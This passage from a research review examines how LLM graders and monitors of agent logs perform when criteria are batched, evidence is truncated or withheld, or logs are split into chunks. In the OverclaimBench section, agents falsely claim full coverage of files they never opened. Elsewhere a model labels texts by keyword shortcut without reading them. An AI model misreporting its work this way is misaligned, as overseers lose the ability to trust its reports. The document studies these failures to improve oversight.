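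Even so, training on the less accurate one-call verdicts made the models only slightly worse. They got the higher test score in six of 16 comparisons. Their scores ranged from 0.039 lower to 0.006 higher, on a scale where 1 is full marks, and averaged about 0.008 lower. When a larger model was trained with a 7-billion-parameter grader, each method gave the higher score in two of four comparisons. These test scores also came from a model grader rather than a person.

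### Many variables for each tweet

In a second experiment, Pipal and colleagues used their human-labeled tweets to test how many variables a model can code at once. They asked the same eight models to code 4, 10 or 25 variables per tweet, with 25 tweets in each prompt. They measured accuracy only on the original four variables and included the others, such as sentiment and sarcasm, only to increase the models' workload.

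With up to 10 variables per call, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy when coding one variable at a time. With 25 variables, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. Combining many variables with larger batches lowered accuracy by no more than the sum of the two separate losses.

Adding variables also lengthens the instructions, from about 2,300 tokens for four variables to 5,700 for 25. To test whether length caused the loss, Pipal and colleagues wrote a 5,700-token control prompt that asked for only four variables and filled the rest with background text on content moderation. All the models did about as well with it as with the short four-variable prompt, so length wasn't the cause.

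Pipal and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to the demands of handling many coding schemes at once. That is plausible, but the control can't separate this effect from that of a longer reply, because the model has to write 625 labels for 25 tweets and 25 variables, compared with 100 in the control. Every stacked prompt also contained at least 25 tweets, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a grader applies a long rubric to a single essay. It also doesn't show how accurate the models were on the other 21 variables.

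### The halo effect

Accuracy on each criterion can hide a halo effect. People who mark an essay on several scales tend to let their overall impression influence every sub-score, so a fluent essay may also get too much credit for its argument. The effect is hard to measure because students who write good sentences often argue well too, so sub-scores would be correlated even without it.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect by fitting a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual sub-score minus the predicted one. If, across many essays, a grader who scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument, the residuals for those two skills are correlated. The halo measure is the average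 correlation over all pairs of skills.

Six inexpensive graders scored 125 Portuguese essays on the five skills of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, once with all five skills in one call and once with a separate call for each. Separate calls reduced the halo for five of the six graders, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistered analysis and calls it exploratory.

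Less halo could also make the total score more accurate, because errors that point the same way add up instead of cancelling. If the errors in five sub-scores each have standard deviation σ and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their sum is

5σ² + 20ρσ² = 5σ²(1 + 4ρ).

If the measured halo is treated as ρ, lowering it from 0.31 to 0.16 cuts the typical error in the total by about 14%. This assumes that separate calls don't change the error in each sub-score. If they increase that error by about 17%, the benefit is gone.

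The halo figures alone don't show whether that happens. Random noise that is independent for each skill also lowers the correlation, and the graders' replies had some deliberate randomness, so part of the fall could come from drawing five separate replies instead of one. The human reference scores for these exams also had a halo, at 0.48, which was higher than for eleven of the twelve graders in the wider audit. When Sunkavalli compared graders with two trained markers on English essays, no grader had more halo than the marker with the higher halo. Separate calls might therefore give students a more informative profile of their strengths while moving the grader's scores further from the human marks used to validate it.

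### One grade or a sum of verdicts

Dev and colleagues compared five grading methods, using five models and four benchmarks that include expert grades. They measured the average difference between the model's grade and the expert's grade, as a share of the grading scale. In the simplest method, called the single rubric, the model reads the experts' rubric and gives one grade.

Two of the alternatives rewrite the prompt. In one, a model expands the rubric into more detailed instructions, and in the other, a program searches for wording that works well on synthetic examples. Neither reliably helped, and on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the expanded rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%.

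Criteria decomposition is the method whose results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues. A model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, a program chooses their weights using synthetic examples, and the grade is a weighted combination of the sub-scores. Dev and colleagues tried it on HarmBench and on student essays, and all five models had higher error with it than with the single rubric. GPT-4.1's error rose from 13.4% to 13.6% on the essays and from 9.8% to 23.5% on HarmBench.

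This is poor evidence against grading criteria separately, because decomposition also changed the criteria and the way they were combined. Neither original rubric adds up points. HarmBench's gives no credit for harmful text that isn't what the user requested, whereas a weighted sum can give such text points for being harmful. The essay rubric allows a score of 3 or below for "one or more" weaknesses, so one serious flaw can hold the grade down, whereas in a weighted sum other strengths can offset that flaw.

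The fifth method, the list of items, is a fairer test. It keeps the experts' own criteria, checks one per call, and adds up the yes-or-no verdicts. Dev and colleagues used it on BioTAQ, which has 48 answers to biology questions with 1 to 22 criteria each, and on TwistDNA, which has 70 logs of agents trying to order a DNA sequence. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| Grader | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, separate calls | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, separate calls |
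|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

On BioTAQ, separate calls helped the three smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues say the differences are within the margins of error and may be due to chance. Chance could explain four of the five differences, but Claude 3.5 Haiku improved by almost 11 points, about 2.8 standard errors even if the two averages are treated as independent. Across all five models, the error with separate calls fell as the lists got longer, although very few questions had the longest lists. On TwistDNA, the single rubric did better for every model.

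### What could explain the conflict

One difference is that Zhang and colleagues checked every verdict, whereas Dev and colleagues checked only the total, where errors can cancel. If a grader wrongly passes two of ten criteria and wrongly fails two others, only 60% of its verdicts are right but the total is correct. If it wrongly passes two and makes no other mistakes, 80% are right but the total is two points too high. A sum of separate verdicts can therefore be less accurate than a single grade, even when most of the verdicts are right, if the mistakes all go in one direction. An accurate total may be enough for a benchmark score, but telling a student which skills to work on requires accurate individual verdicts.

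Grader size explains more. Performance fell most for Qwen2.5-3B in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and for GPT-5-nano in Pipal and colleagues' experiment. On BioTAQ, only the smaller models did better with separate calls. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models do poorly with several criteria in one prompt. But size can't explain the TwistDNA results, where the small models also did better with the single rubric.

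The kind of criteria may explain that. BioTAQ's criteria and many of those in Zhang and colleagues' rubrics ask whether an answer contains a particular point, which a grader can check without judging the whole answer. TwistDNA's scale measures how far an agent got with a task, and its logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Whether one step succeeded may depend on what happened at another, so a grader that considers the steps one at a time could misjudge them. Dev and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would also fit the results on essays and HarmBench, where the rubrics call for an overall judgement.

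Most of the graders in these comparisons are also old by now. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether two cheap classifiers, which return probabilities without writing text, could replace three newer graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran the graders on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an item and a criterion, both with a separate call for each criterion and with the whole rubric in one call. Either way, each classifier was significantly less accurate than the graders in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. That suggests the choice between separate calls and whole rubrics matters little for current fast models. But the evidence is indirect, since a difference of a few points between the two could leave those counts almost unchanged.

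### The price of separate calls

Rao and Callison-Burch also note that separate calls raise the cost far less than the number of requests. Prompt caching can have this effect if the criterion comes last in the prompt, because every call after the first then reuses the text to be graded as well as the instructions. Let T be the number of tokens in the instructions and the text together, q the number in a criterion and K the number of criteria, with c again the relative price of a cached token. Ignoring output and any charge for filling the cache, the cost is

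- T + Kq for one call with the whole rubric;
- T(1 + (K − 1)c) + Kq for separate calls.

Grading a 100,000-token log on ten short criteria costs about 1.9 times as much with separate calls as with one call if cached tokens are a tenth of the normal price, and about ten times as much without caching. The first call has to fill the cache before the others start, so an operator who sends all ten at once may lose the discount.

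Splitting the ten criteria into two calls of five would cost only about 10% more than one call. Pipal and colleagues' results suggest that most models can handle five criteria per call, at least when the verdicts are short labels.

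## Experiments that cut, compress or withhold the grader's input

The most direct way to test whether shortening a text changes the verdicts is to grade the same items with both the full and the shortened text. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with short answers about financial regulation and the other with transcripts of customer-service agents.

### The same items with cut and full text

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. For 344 of the questions, a small grader, phi4-mini, compared each model's answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect, giving 4,128 verdicts in total. The grading prompts included only the first 300 characters of the reference answer and the first 500 of the model's answer.

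Pall later removed these caps and regraded the 449 answers they had affected. This changed 52 verdicts (11.6%), 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect. As with batching, most of the changes cancelled out in the total, so the number of correct answers fell by only 14, or 0.3% of all 4,128.

Cutting off the end of an answer could explain changes in both directions, because models often show a calculation before they give the final figure. A grader that can't see that figure may reject a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because the working looks sound. Graders sometimes accept such wrong answers even when they can see the final figure. In an earlier trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, Pall checked 28 verdicts by hand and found three errors. In all three, the grader had accepted an answer with correct intermediate steps and a wrong conclusion.

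Pall doesn't report how many of the 52 changes were corrections. The new version of the program also set the grader's context window differently, so the caps may not explain every change. Regrading some unaffected answers would have provided a baseline. The affected answers came mostly from five of the twelve models. A cap that affects some models more than others can change their ranking even if it barely changes the overall total.

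In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found much less effect with longer material. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. GPT-4.1-mini read each transcript and passed or failed the agent. Its prompt included at most 600 characters of each tool result, and if the transcript exceeded 12,000 characters, a marker replaced the middle. Im also ran a version of the grader with the policy in its prompt.

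Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes on whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it changed the customer's records only when it should have. Im then regraded these episodes with the full transcripts, 57 of which were longer than 12,000 characters. The table gives agreement with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

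| | Cut, no policy | Full, no policy | Cut, with policy | Full, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the task | 58.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| Agreement on policy compliance | 67.2% | 68.0% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Agreement on record changes | 57.5% | 58.1% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Agreement on all three together | 49.6% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 51.3% |
| Forbidden record changes passed, of 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
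| Wrong decisions about record changes caught, of 53 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The full transcript changed 8 of 120 verdicts without the policy and 5 with it, and 9 of these 13 changes were from fail to pass. Some of the changes are probably noise, since two calls on the same transcript disagreed about 2% of the time. None of the differences in agreement on the three separate points was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, because the interval for agreement on the task without the policy extends to a gain of 6 points.

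Truncation clearly wasn't the main problem with these graders. In one episode, a customer asked the airline's agent for a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled the reservation anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the grader passed the episode. The labelled episodes included 11 with a forbidden change of this kind, and the grader passed 10 of them even with the full transcript.

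GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did better with the same full transcripts. It passed 6 of the 11 episodes with forbidden changes when it didn't have the policy, and none when it did. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that were correct on all three points, compared with 11 without it. A simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 correct episodes. The rule checks only whether the agent changed a record when the answer key expects no change, or failed to change one when the key expects a change.

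These transcripts are short for agent logs. The longest had 26,195 characters, or roughly 6,500 tokens, so the 12,000-character limit removed little more than half of it. Truncation saved almost no money, since regrading all 120 episodes in full, with and without the policy and with two calls each, cost $0.64. The result is weak evidence about a million-token log, because the same limit would remove nearly all of it.

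### Evidence that never reaches the grader

Some graders, such as Inspect's by default, do not receive the steps between the question and the final answer. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk to measure what such graders miss.

A fixed script handles each case correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then inserts a single fault into a copy of the script's actions and reruns them. Mohammadi used 100 clean records and 300 faulty ones, with 50 faults of each of six types. Nobody had to label the records by hand, because the program sets the type and location of each fault.

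Four of the fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged. In these, the agent pays a refund without checking eligibility, refunds the wrong amount, requests the policy for an item that doesn't exist, or looks up the order again instead of reading the policy. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, graded the records using only the customer's request and the final reply. It identified between 34% and 76% of the faulty records, depending on the fault type.

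That result can't reflect an ability to detect faults, because the grader's prompt for each of these faulty records is identical to its prompt for the clean record. The grader is therefore exactly as likely to flag one as the other.

Paired discrimination exposes this. It is the flag rate on faulty records minus the flag rate on the clean records they were made from. If v is 1 for a flagged record and 0 for any other, then over n faults it equals

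(1/n) × Σ [v(faulty record) − v(clean original)].

Suppose a grader flags 38 of 50 faulty records and also flags 38 of their 50 clean originals. Its recall is 76%, but its paired discrimination is zero. A grader that flags everything also scores zero, while one that flags every faulty record and no clean originals scores 1. In Mohammadi's experiment, the grader given only the request and the reply scored zero on all four types.

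Its recall measured only how often it flagged certain kinds of cases, whether or not they had a fault. Among the clean records, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 cases where the customer had already received a refund, and none of the other 50. Recall was therefore highest for the two fault types that can occur only when a refund is due. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

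Sorting the faults by their consequences doesn't solve this problem. Across all six types, recall was 84% for faults that led to the wrong refund or escalation and 45% for the rest, but paired discrimination was only 0.39 and 0.05, respectively. The problem is even clearer with Llama-3.1-8B, which was given every step and had 99% recall, but also flagged all 100 clean records.

The 14B model did much better when given the whole record and instructions to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean records. With only 100 clean records, though, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of records were faulty, a false-alarm rate that high would reduce the grader's precision to 55%.

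These two graders differ in both material and instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. The table shows paired discrimination on the faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| Material | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Whole record | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Neither instruction helped when the grader couldn't see the agent's steps. Once the steps were included, even the grader told to judge the reply caught every refund that the agent paid without checking eligibility or in the wrong amount. The instruction still mattered, because that grader caught only 6 of 50 repeated order lookups.

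A grader may not use the evidence in its prompt, just as models may skip files they could have opened. In 50 of the faulty records, the reply ended with one of four invented statements, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The grader that checked each step caught one of these statements in all 8 records that contained it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 records.

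Artificial faults may also make access to the steps look more valuable than it is in practice. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk in 60 cases, and an automatic check found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which changes the reply. The grader that checked each step flagged 6 of the 13 faulty cases and 4 of the other 47. The grader that saw only the request and reply flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. These numbers are small, and the automatic check misses two of the fault types. But they suggest that the harm from withholding the steps depends on how many real faults don't change the reply.

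*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used seven public benchmarks to study grading when the source documents are missing. In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A model answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price per square foot.

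Three graders judged 1,100 human-labelled claims from the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates) was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing source.

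Missing evidence can also make a grader flag correct sentences as errors. On news summaries, a grader without the original article caught 93% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught 84% and flagged only 31% of the correct ones, so recall alone is a misleading measure of whether the article helped.

An irrelevant document can increase recall. When the grader received the source for a different question, the share of marked errors it caught rose from 61% to 76%. It simply flagged more problems, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, it caught 92% of marked errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. These recall figures depend on how a small model matched flagged problems to marked errors. On a larger sample from the same benchmark, the right source no longer improved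 recall under a stricter matching rule based on quoted text. The LLM-AggreFact results don't depend on such matching, because each claim has a single label.

Reference answers are short, and many benchmarks already include them, but they were a poor replacement for the long source when grading news summaries. Balanced accuracy was 77% with the article, 55% with a human-written reference summary instead, and 62% with both. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because an article has many acceptable summaries, so the grader flagged correct sentences that the reference didn't cover. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference worked better than the source (92% compared with 85%).

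Missing evidence does further damage when a system acts on the grader's complaints. In one experiment, models revised their responses after feedback from a grader that hadn't seen the models' instructions, and the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. When told to revise without feedback, they met 87% of requirements.

### Comparisons that mix truncation with difficulty

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, had graders predict which of two pieces of code a developer preferred. Six of the graders could take in only 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so some examples were truncated to fit. In 16 of 18 comparisons, graders were less accurate on the truncated examples than on those that fit in full. Accuracy for Atla Selene 1, a model trained for grading, fell from 47% to 18% on code completion.

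This is weak evidence that truncation caused the loss, because the truncated examples were different examples from the ones that fit, and longer files may be harder to judge. One could check this by comparing short and long examples for a grader whose context window fits them all, but Mittal and colleagues list only the best overall accuracy for each task. One of the two exceptions, a grader that scored 55% on full examples and 100% on truncated ones, probably reflects only a few cases.

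A similar problem arises when the graded response itself is cut off. In Pall's study, the programs that saved the models' answers kept only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters. Of the 4,128 answers, 554 (13.4%) were exactly as long as their limit. The share was 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% for two smaller models.

Pall checked the 190 questions on which every model's answer was below its limit and found that the study's main finding, that a model's rank depends heavily on the scoring rule, held there too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under string matching but tied for first when either the string match or the grader could mark an answer correct. But those questions may be unusual in having short answers, so the check can't show what would have happened on the others. The saved data also don't record why a model stopped writing, so nobody can tell which answers had already hit the model's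 own output limit.

### Fitting a long record into the prompt

Programs that prepare agent logs for grading often combine several ways of shortening them. The simplest is a character cap, which keeps the first few hundred characters of each message. This may work for an error message but not for a customer's order, where the decisive field can be anywhere. How often a cap cuts a message also depends on the kind of log. In tau2-bench, 59.4% of tool results in the shop cases were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline cases.

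Another step is to remove duplicates. Agent software typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so a log of every request contains many copies of the early messages. If each of 100 turns adds one message, the log holds 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are new. Removing the copies makes the log about fifty times shorter without losing anything. But a program that only compares text may also remove actions that the agent really did repeat. One of the faults in Mohammadi's study is a second lookup of the same order, which such a program could delete. None of the experiments in this section tested how removing duplicates affects verdicts.

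The program then has to serialise the messages, which means writing them out as a single text, and decide what to drop if they exceed the budget. Im's study shows how this can go wrong. Besides the graders, it tested a verifier, a model that approves or rejects an agent's changes to customer records before they happen. The verifier read a digest of the conversation instead of the full text. A program made the digest as follows:

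1. Take the 20 most recent messages.
2. Keep the first 800 characters of each.
3. If the result is longer than 6,000 characters, use only the 8 most recent messages.

In one shop case, the verifier rejected the agent's legitimate change to an order five times. From the second rejection on, its stated reason was that the conversation didn't confirm that the order was pending. The tool result did include the order's status, but it began at character 950, beyond the cap. In another case, long tool results pushed the digest over its budget of 6,000 characters. The program cuts an over-budget digest to 8 messages, so a single extra character can remove twelve messages. Here the cut removed the step where the customer's identity was confirmed, and the verifier then rejected valid requests because the customer was "not authenticated".

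Both times, the verifier treated a fact missing from the digest as a condition the agent hadn't met. Im traced only two such rejections and didn't rerun the experiment with a repaired digest, so it is unclear how common they were. The graders in the same study may have been less sensitive to truncation because they passed nearly everything and so made little use of the details. A similar cut had affected the material prepared for the human labellers, but Im fixed it before labelling began. Otherwise, the human labels might have been wrong for the same reason as the verifier's decisions.

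Selecting text by relevance can work much better than cutting it by position. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim in an answer, or 11% of the source. It caught 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Giving the grader everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false alarms.

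A few well-chosen sentences can thus give a grader most of what it needs from a whole document, at least when it is checking specific claims. Selecting sentences is less suited to finding a step that the agent skipped, because no passage in the log describes it. Kumar and colleagues also improved grading without removing any text. They numbered the source sentences and required the grader to cite one for each complaint, which reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by only half a point.

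Operators can test any of these steps without calling a grader, by shortening a faulty log and its clean original with the same program and comparing the results. If the two shortened texts are identical, the program has removed all evidence of the fault, and no grader that reads only that text can have a paired discrimination above zero except by chance.

### Splitting a record and merging the verdicts

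Splitting a log into chunks keeps all the text. It may also improve accuracy, because graders can do worse on long inputs even when those inputs fit in the context window. When Kumar and colleagues hid the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents, recall fell by 2 to 5 points. But each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm if one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole log, as it is under Scout's rule for yes-or-no questions.

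Even if the grader wrongly flags only 1% of clean chunks and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 39% of clean 50-chunk logs (1 − 0.99^50). A log of eight million tokens splits into 50 chunks if each chunk fills 80% of a 200,000-token context window. To wrongly flag only 5% of these clean logs, the grader could wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of clean chunks (1 − 0.95^(1/50)).

Showing that a grader is this accurate takes a lot of clean material. Mohammadi's step-checking grader had no false alarms on 100 clean records, but the confidence interval means its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate per chunk, it would wrongly flag 84% of clean 50-chunk logs. An operator would need about 3,700 clean chunks with no false alarms to lower the interval's upper end to 0.1%.

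The merging rule also inflates recall. If only one of a faulty log's 50 chunks shows the fault, and the grader flags that chunk with probability 60% and each of the others with probability 1%, it flags the log with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.99^49, or 76%, although it detects the fault only 60% of the time. Since it also flags 39% of clean logs, paired discrimination is about 0.36. If ten of 1,000 logs were faulty, the operator would have to review about 400 flagged logs to find seven or eight of the faulty ones.

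A stricter rule that required two flagged chunks would reduce false alarms to about 9% of clean logs, but recall would fall to 27%, because a fault that appears in one chunk would count only if the grader also flagged another. Paired discrimination would drop to about 0.18. Scout's rules for other kinds of answers can hide such a fault even more. If one chunk gets a score of 10 for misconduct and the other 49 get 0, the average is 0.2, and a majority vote among labels would discard the faulty chunk's label.

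Errors on chunks from the same log are unlikely to be independent. If an agent has a harmless habit that triggers false alarms, those alarms will tend to occur together in that agent's logs. The grader would then flag fewer clean logs than the calculation suggests, though never fewer than 1% if each chunk has a 1% false-alarm rate. Operators can find the actual rate by running the whole procedure, including the merging, on complete clean logs.

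Grading flagged chunks a second time could remove many false alarms, but only if the second grading doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Im's grader gave the same verdict in 98.2% of pairs of calls, even though it often disagreed with the human labels. A different model, or the same model with more of the surrounding log, would be a more useful second check than another run of the same prompt.

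Splitting can also separate an action from the evidence needed to judge it. Suppose a clean log has an eligibility check in one chunk and a refund in the next, while a faulty log has the refund but no check. The refund chunk could be identical in both logs, so a grader given only that chunk can't determine whether the agent made the check. The earlier chunk in the faulty log may not look wrong either, because the agent could still make the check later. Adding a short list of all earlier tool calls to each chunk would show whether the check had taken place.

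## Shortcuts found in labels and in records of what was read

A grader takes a shortcut when it gives a verdict without doing the work the rubric requires, whether or not it intends to deceive. It might grade an answer it never opened, or fail an answer because of a phrase in the first line. The verdict can still be right, so comparing it with human labels may not reveal the shortcut.

Shortcuts leave evidence in the log of what a grader read and in the labels it gave. If a grader has to open files itself, the log shows which ones it read. But if the text is already in the prompt, the log can't show whether the grader used it, so the evidence has to come from the labels. A grader may almost never use one label, give scores that don't fit its own findings, or change its verdict when only an irrelevant detail changes. These patterns can also have innocent explanations. For example, a label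 may be rare because the behaviour it describes is rare.

### Coverage in OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether agents read the files they are supposed to review. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. In each task, the agent writes a one-page brief and says how it scoped its review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

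The material for each task was small enough for any of the eight proprietary models to read in full. The proofs came to about 381,000 tokens, or 76% of the smallest context window among those models, and no other task took up more than 27% of that window.

Coverage is the share of the assigned material that demonstrably entered the model's context. A program computes it from the agent's log without help from a model:

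1. It collects every line of every file, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
2. It keeps only the lines that occur in a single file, because a closing bracket or a standard heading can't show which file the agent opened.
3. It searches for these lines in everything the agent's tools returned, including the tools of any subagents (helpers to which the main agent hands part of the work).

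A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears. This standard is lenient because a keyword search that prints one such line of a long file is enough. Naming a file or compiling it without displaying it doesn't count. The program separately computes the share of all unique lines that appeared, which measures how deeply the agent read.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files. It classified 409 reports (52.8%) as explicitly claiming full coverage and 213 (27.5%) as not disclosing the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

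In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all. Omissions could be harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

A brief on the main risks doesn't necessarily require reading every file, which might explain the low coverage but not a claim to have read them all. The material was small enough that the proprietary models can't have run out of space, though Smyth and colleagues can't exclude this for the four open-weight models. The evidence is weaker on how the reports were sorted, because a model did the sorting. When Opus 4.8 repeated each verdict eight times, all eight agreed on 91.1% of the runs, but this tests its consistency rather than its accuracy.

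### Planted defects

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task to see whether incomplete reading had consequences. One defect was a fraud alarm with its response switched off. For each defect, they recorded every line an agent would need to see to recognise it.

They validated the defects by giving a model only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect when all the evidence was present and report nothing once they had repaired it. When the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to report nothing if any of them was missing. An agent that reported the defect had therefore probably read all the evidence.

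| Type of run | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Those that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, so the false claim itself doesn't explain the difference. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were also harder to find, so the pooled ratio mixes tasks of different difficulty. Comparisons within each task would be more informative.

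Reporting a defect is more clearly connected with reading the evidence for it. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had entered their context and 1.8% when any of it was missing. Together with the totals, these rates imply that agents hadn't fully read the evidence for about four fifths of the defects they missed.

In the other cases, the agent had the evidence and still didn't report the defect. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve or reject a single faulty proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if recalling the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. High coverage therefore shows that the model had the evidence, but not that it checked it. Mohammadi's step-checking grader likewise missed most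 of the invented statements despite having the whole record.

Only 19.3% of all runs covered every unique line. Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

### What delegation changed

Splitting the reading among subagents is an obvious remedy. Smyth and colleagues tested it in 1,200 further runs with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

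| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved both reading and detection. The figures also imply that misleading reports fell by about a third across all runs, from 276 to 183 of 600. They fell for five of the six models and rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 5, from 45 to 48 of 100. The last row suggests that delegation made reports less honest, but it compares different sets of runs. Subagents completed many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may be unusual.

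Operators who require delegation can therefore expect better coverage. But the agent's account of its coverage is still unreliable, because when a review remained incomplete, the agent almost never disclosed the gap.

### From reviews to grading

The rates from these tasks don't carry over to grading batches, because the tasks are reviews. A reviewer looks for the most important problems and can sensibly skip some files, but a grader must give a verdict on every item. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

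The method works for agents that open the items themselves. If an agent grades a folder of essays, the operator can use the same line matching to list the essays that never entered its context. A verdict on one of those essays is a shortcut, whatever the agent reports about its work. Matching lines in the tool output would also reveal essays that the agent opened but that the software truncated before the model saw them. The method can't help with an in-context batch, because every item is in the prompt and coverage is complete even if the grader ignores half of the text.

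*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) includes a small direct test of labelling. In each of four runs, a model had to label 50 texts as positive, negative or neutral using its own judgement. GPT-5.4 Mini saw 25 of the texts in a preview and then wrote a short program that labelled all 50 by keyword. The program labelled texts with words such as "fantastic" as positive, texts with words such as "regret" as negative, and texts with both kinds of words or neither as neutral. The model never looked at the other 25 texts, and its labels didn't match the correct ones.

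An Opus model failed for a different reason. It retyped its results instead of returning the variable that held them. GPT-5.5 labelled the texts by hand and passed. The test ran each model only once, so it shows that the keyword shortcut can happen but not how often it does.

An operator might also have detected this shortcut by comparing the share of neutral labels among seen and unseen texts. GPT-5.4 Mini took its keywords from the texts it had seen, so an unseen text was more likely to contain none of them and be labeled neutral. If the texts are in random order, a large difference between the two shares is hard to explain without a shortcut.

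### A label that small graders hardly use

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a shortcut of this kind, or something close to it, by counting labels. Eight graders read the same responses to harmful requests and decided whether the tested model had refused, evaded, complied or written gibberish. The study's main comparison used 900 responses from each of two tested models. These are the counts for the second, Gemma-3-12B:

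| Grader | Refused | Evasive | Complied | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 |
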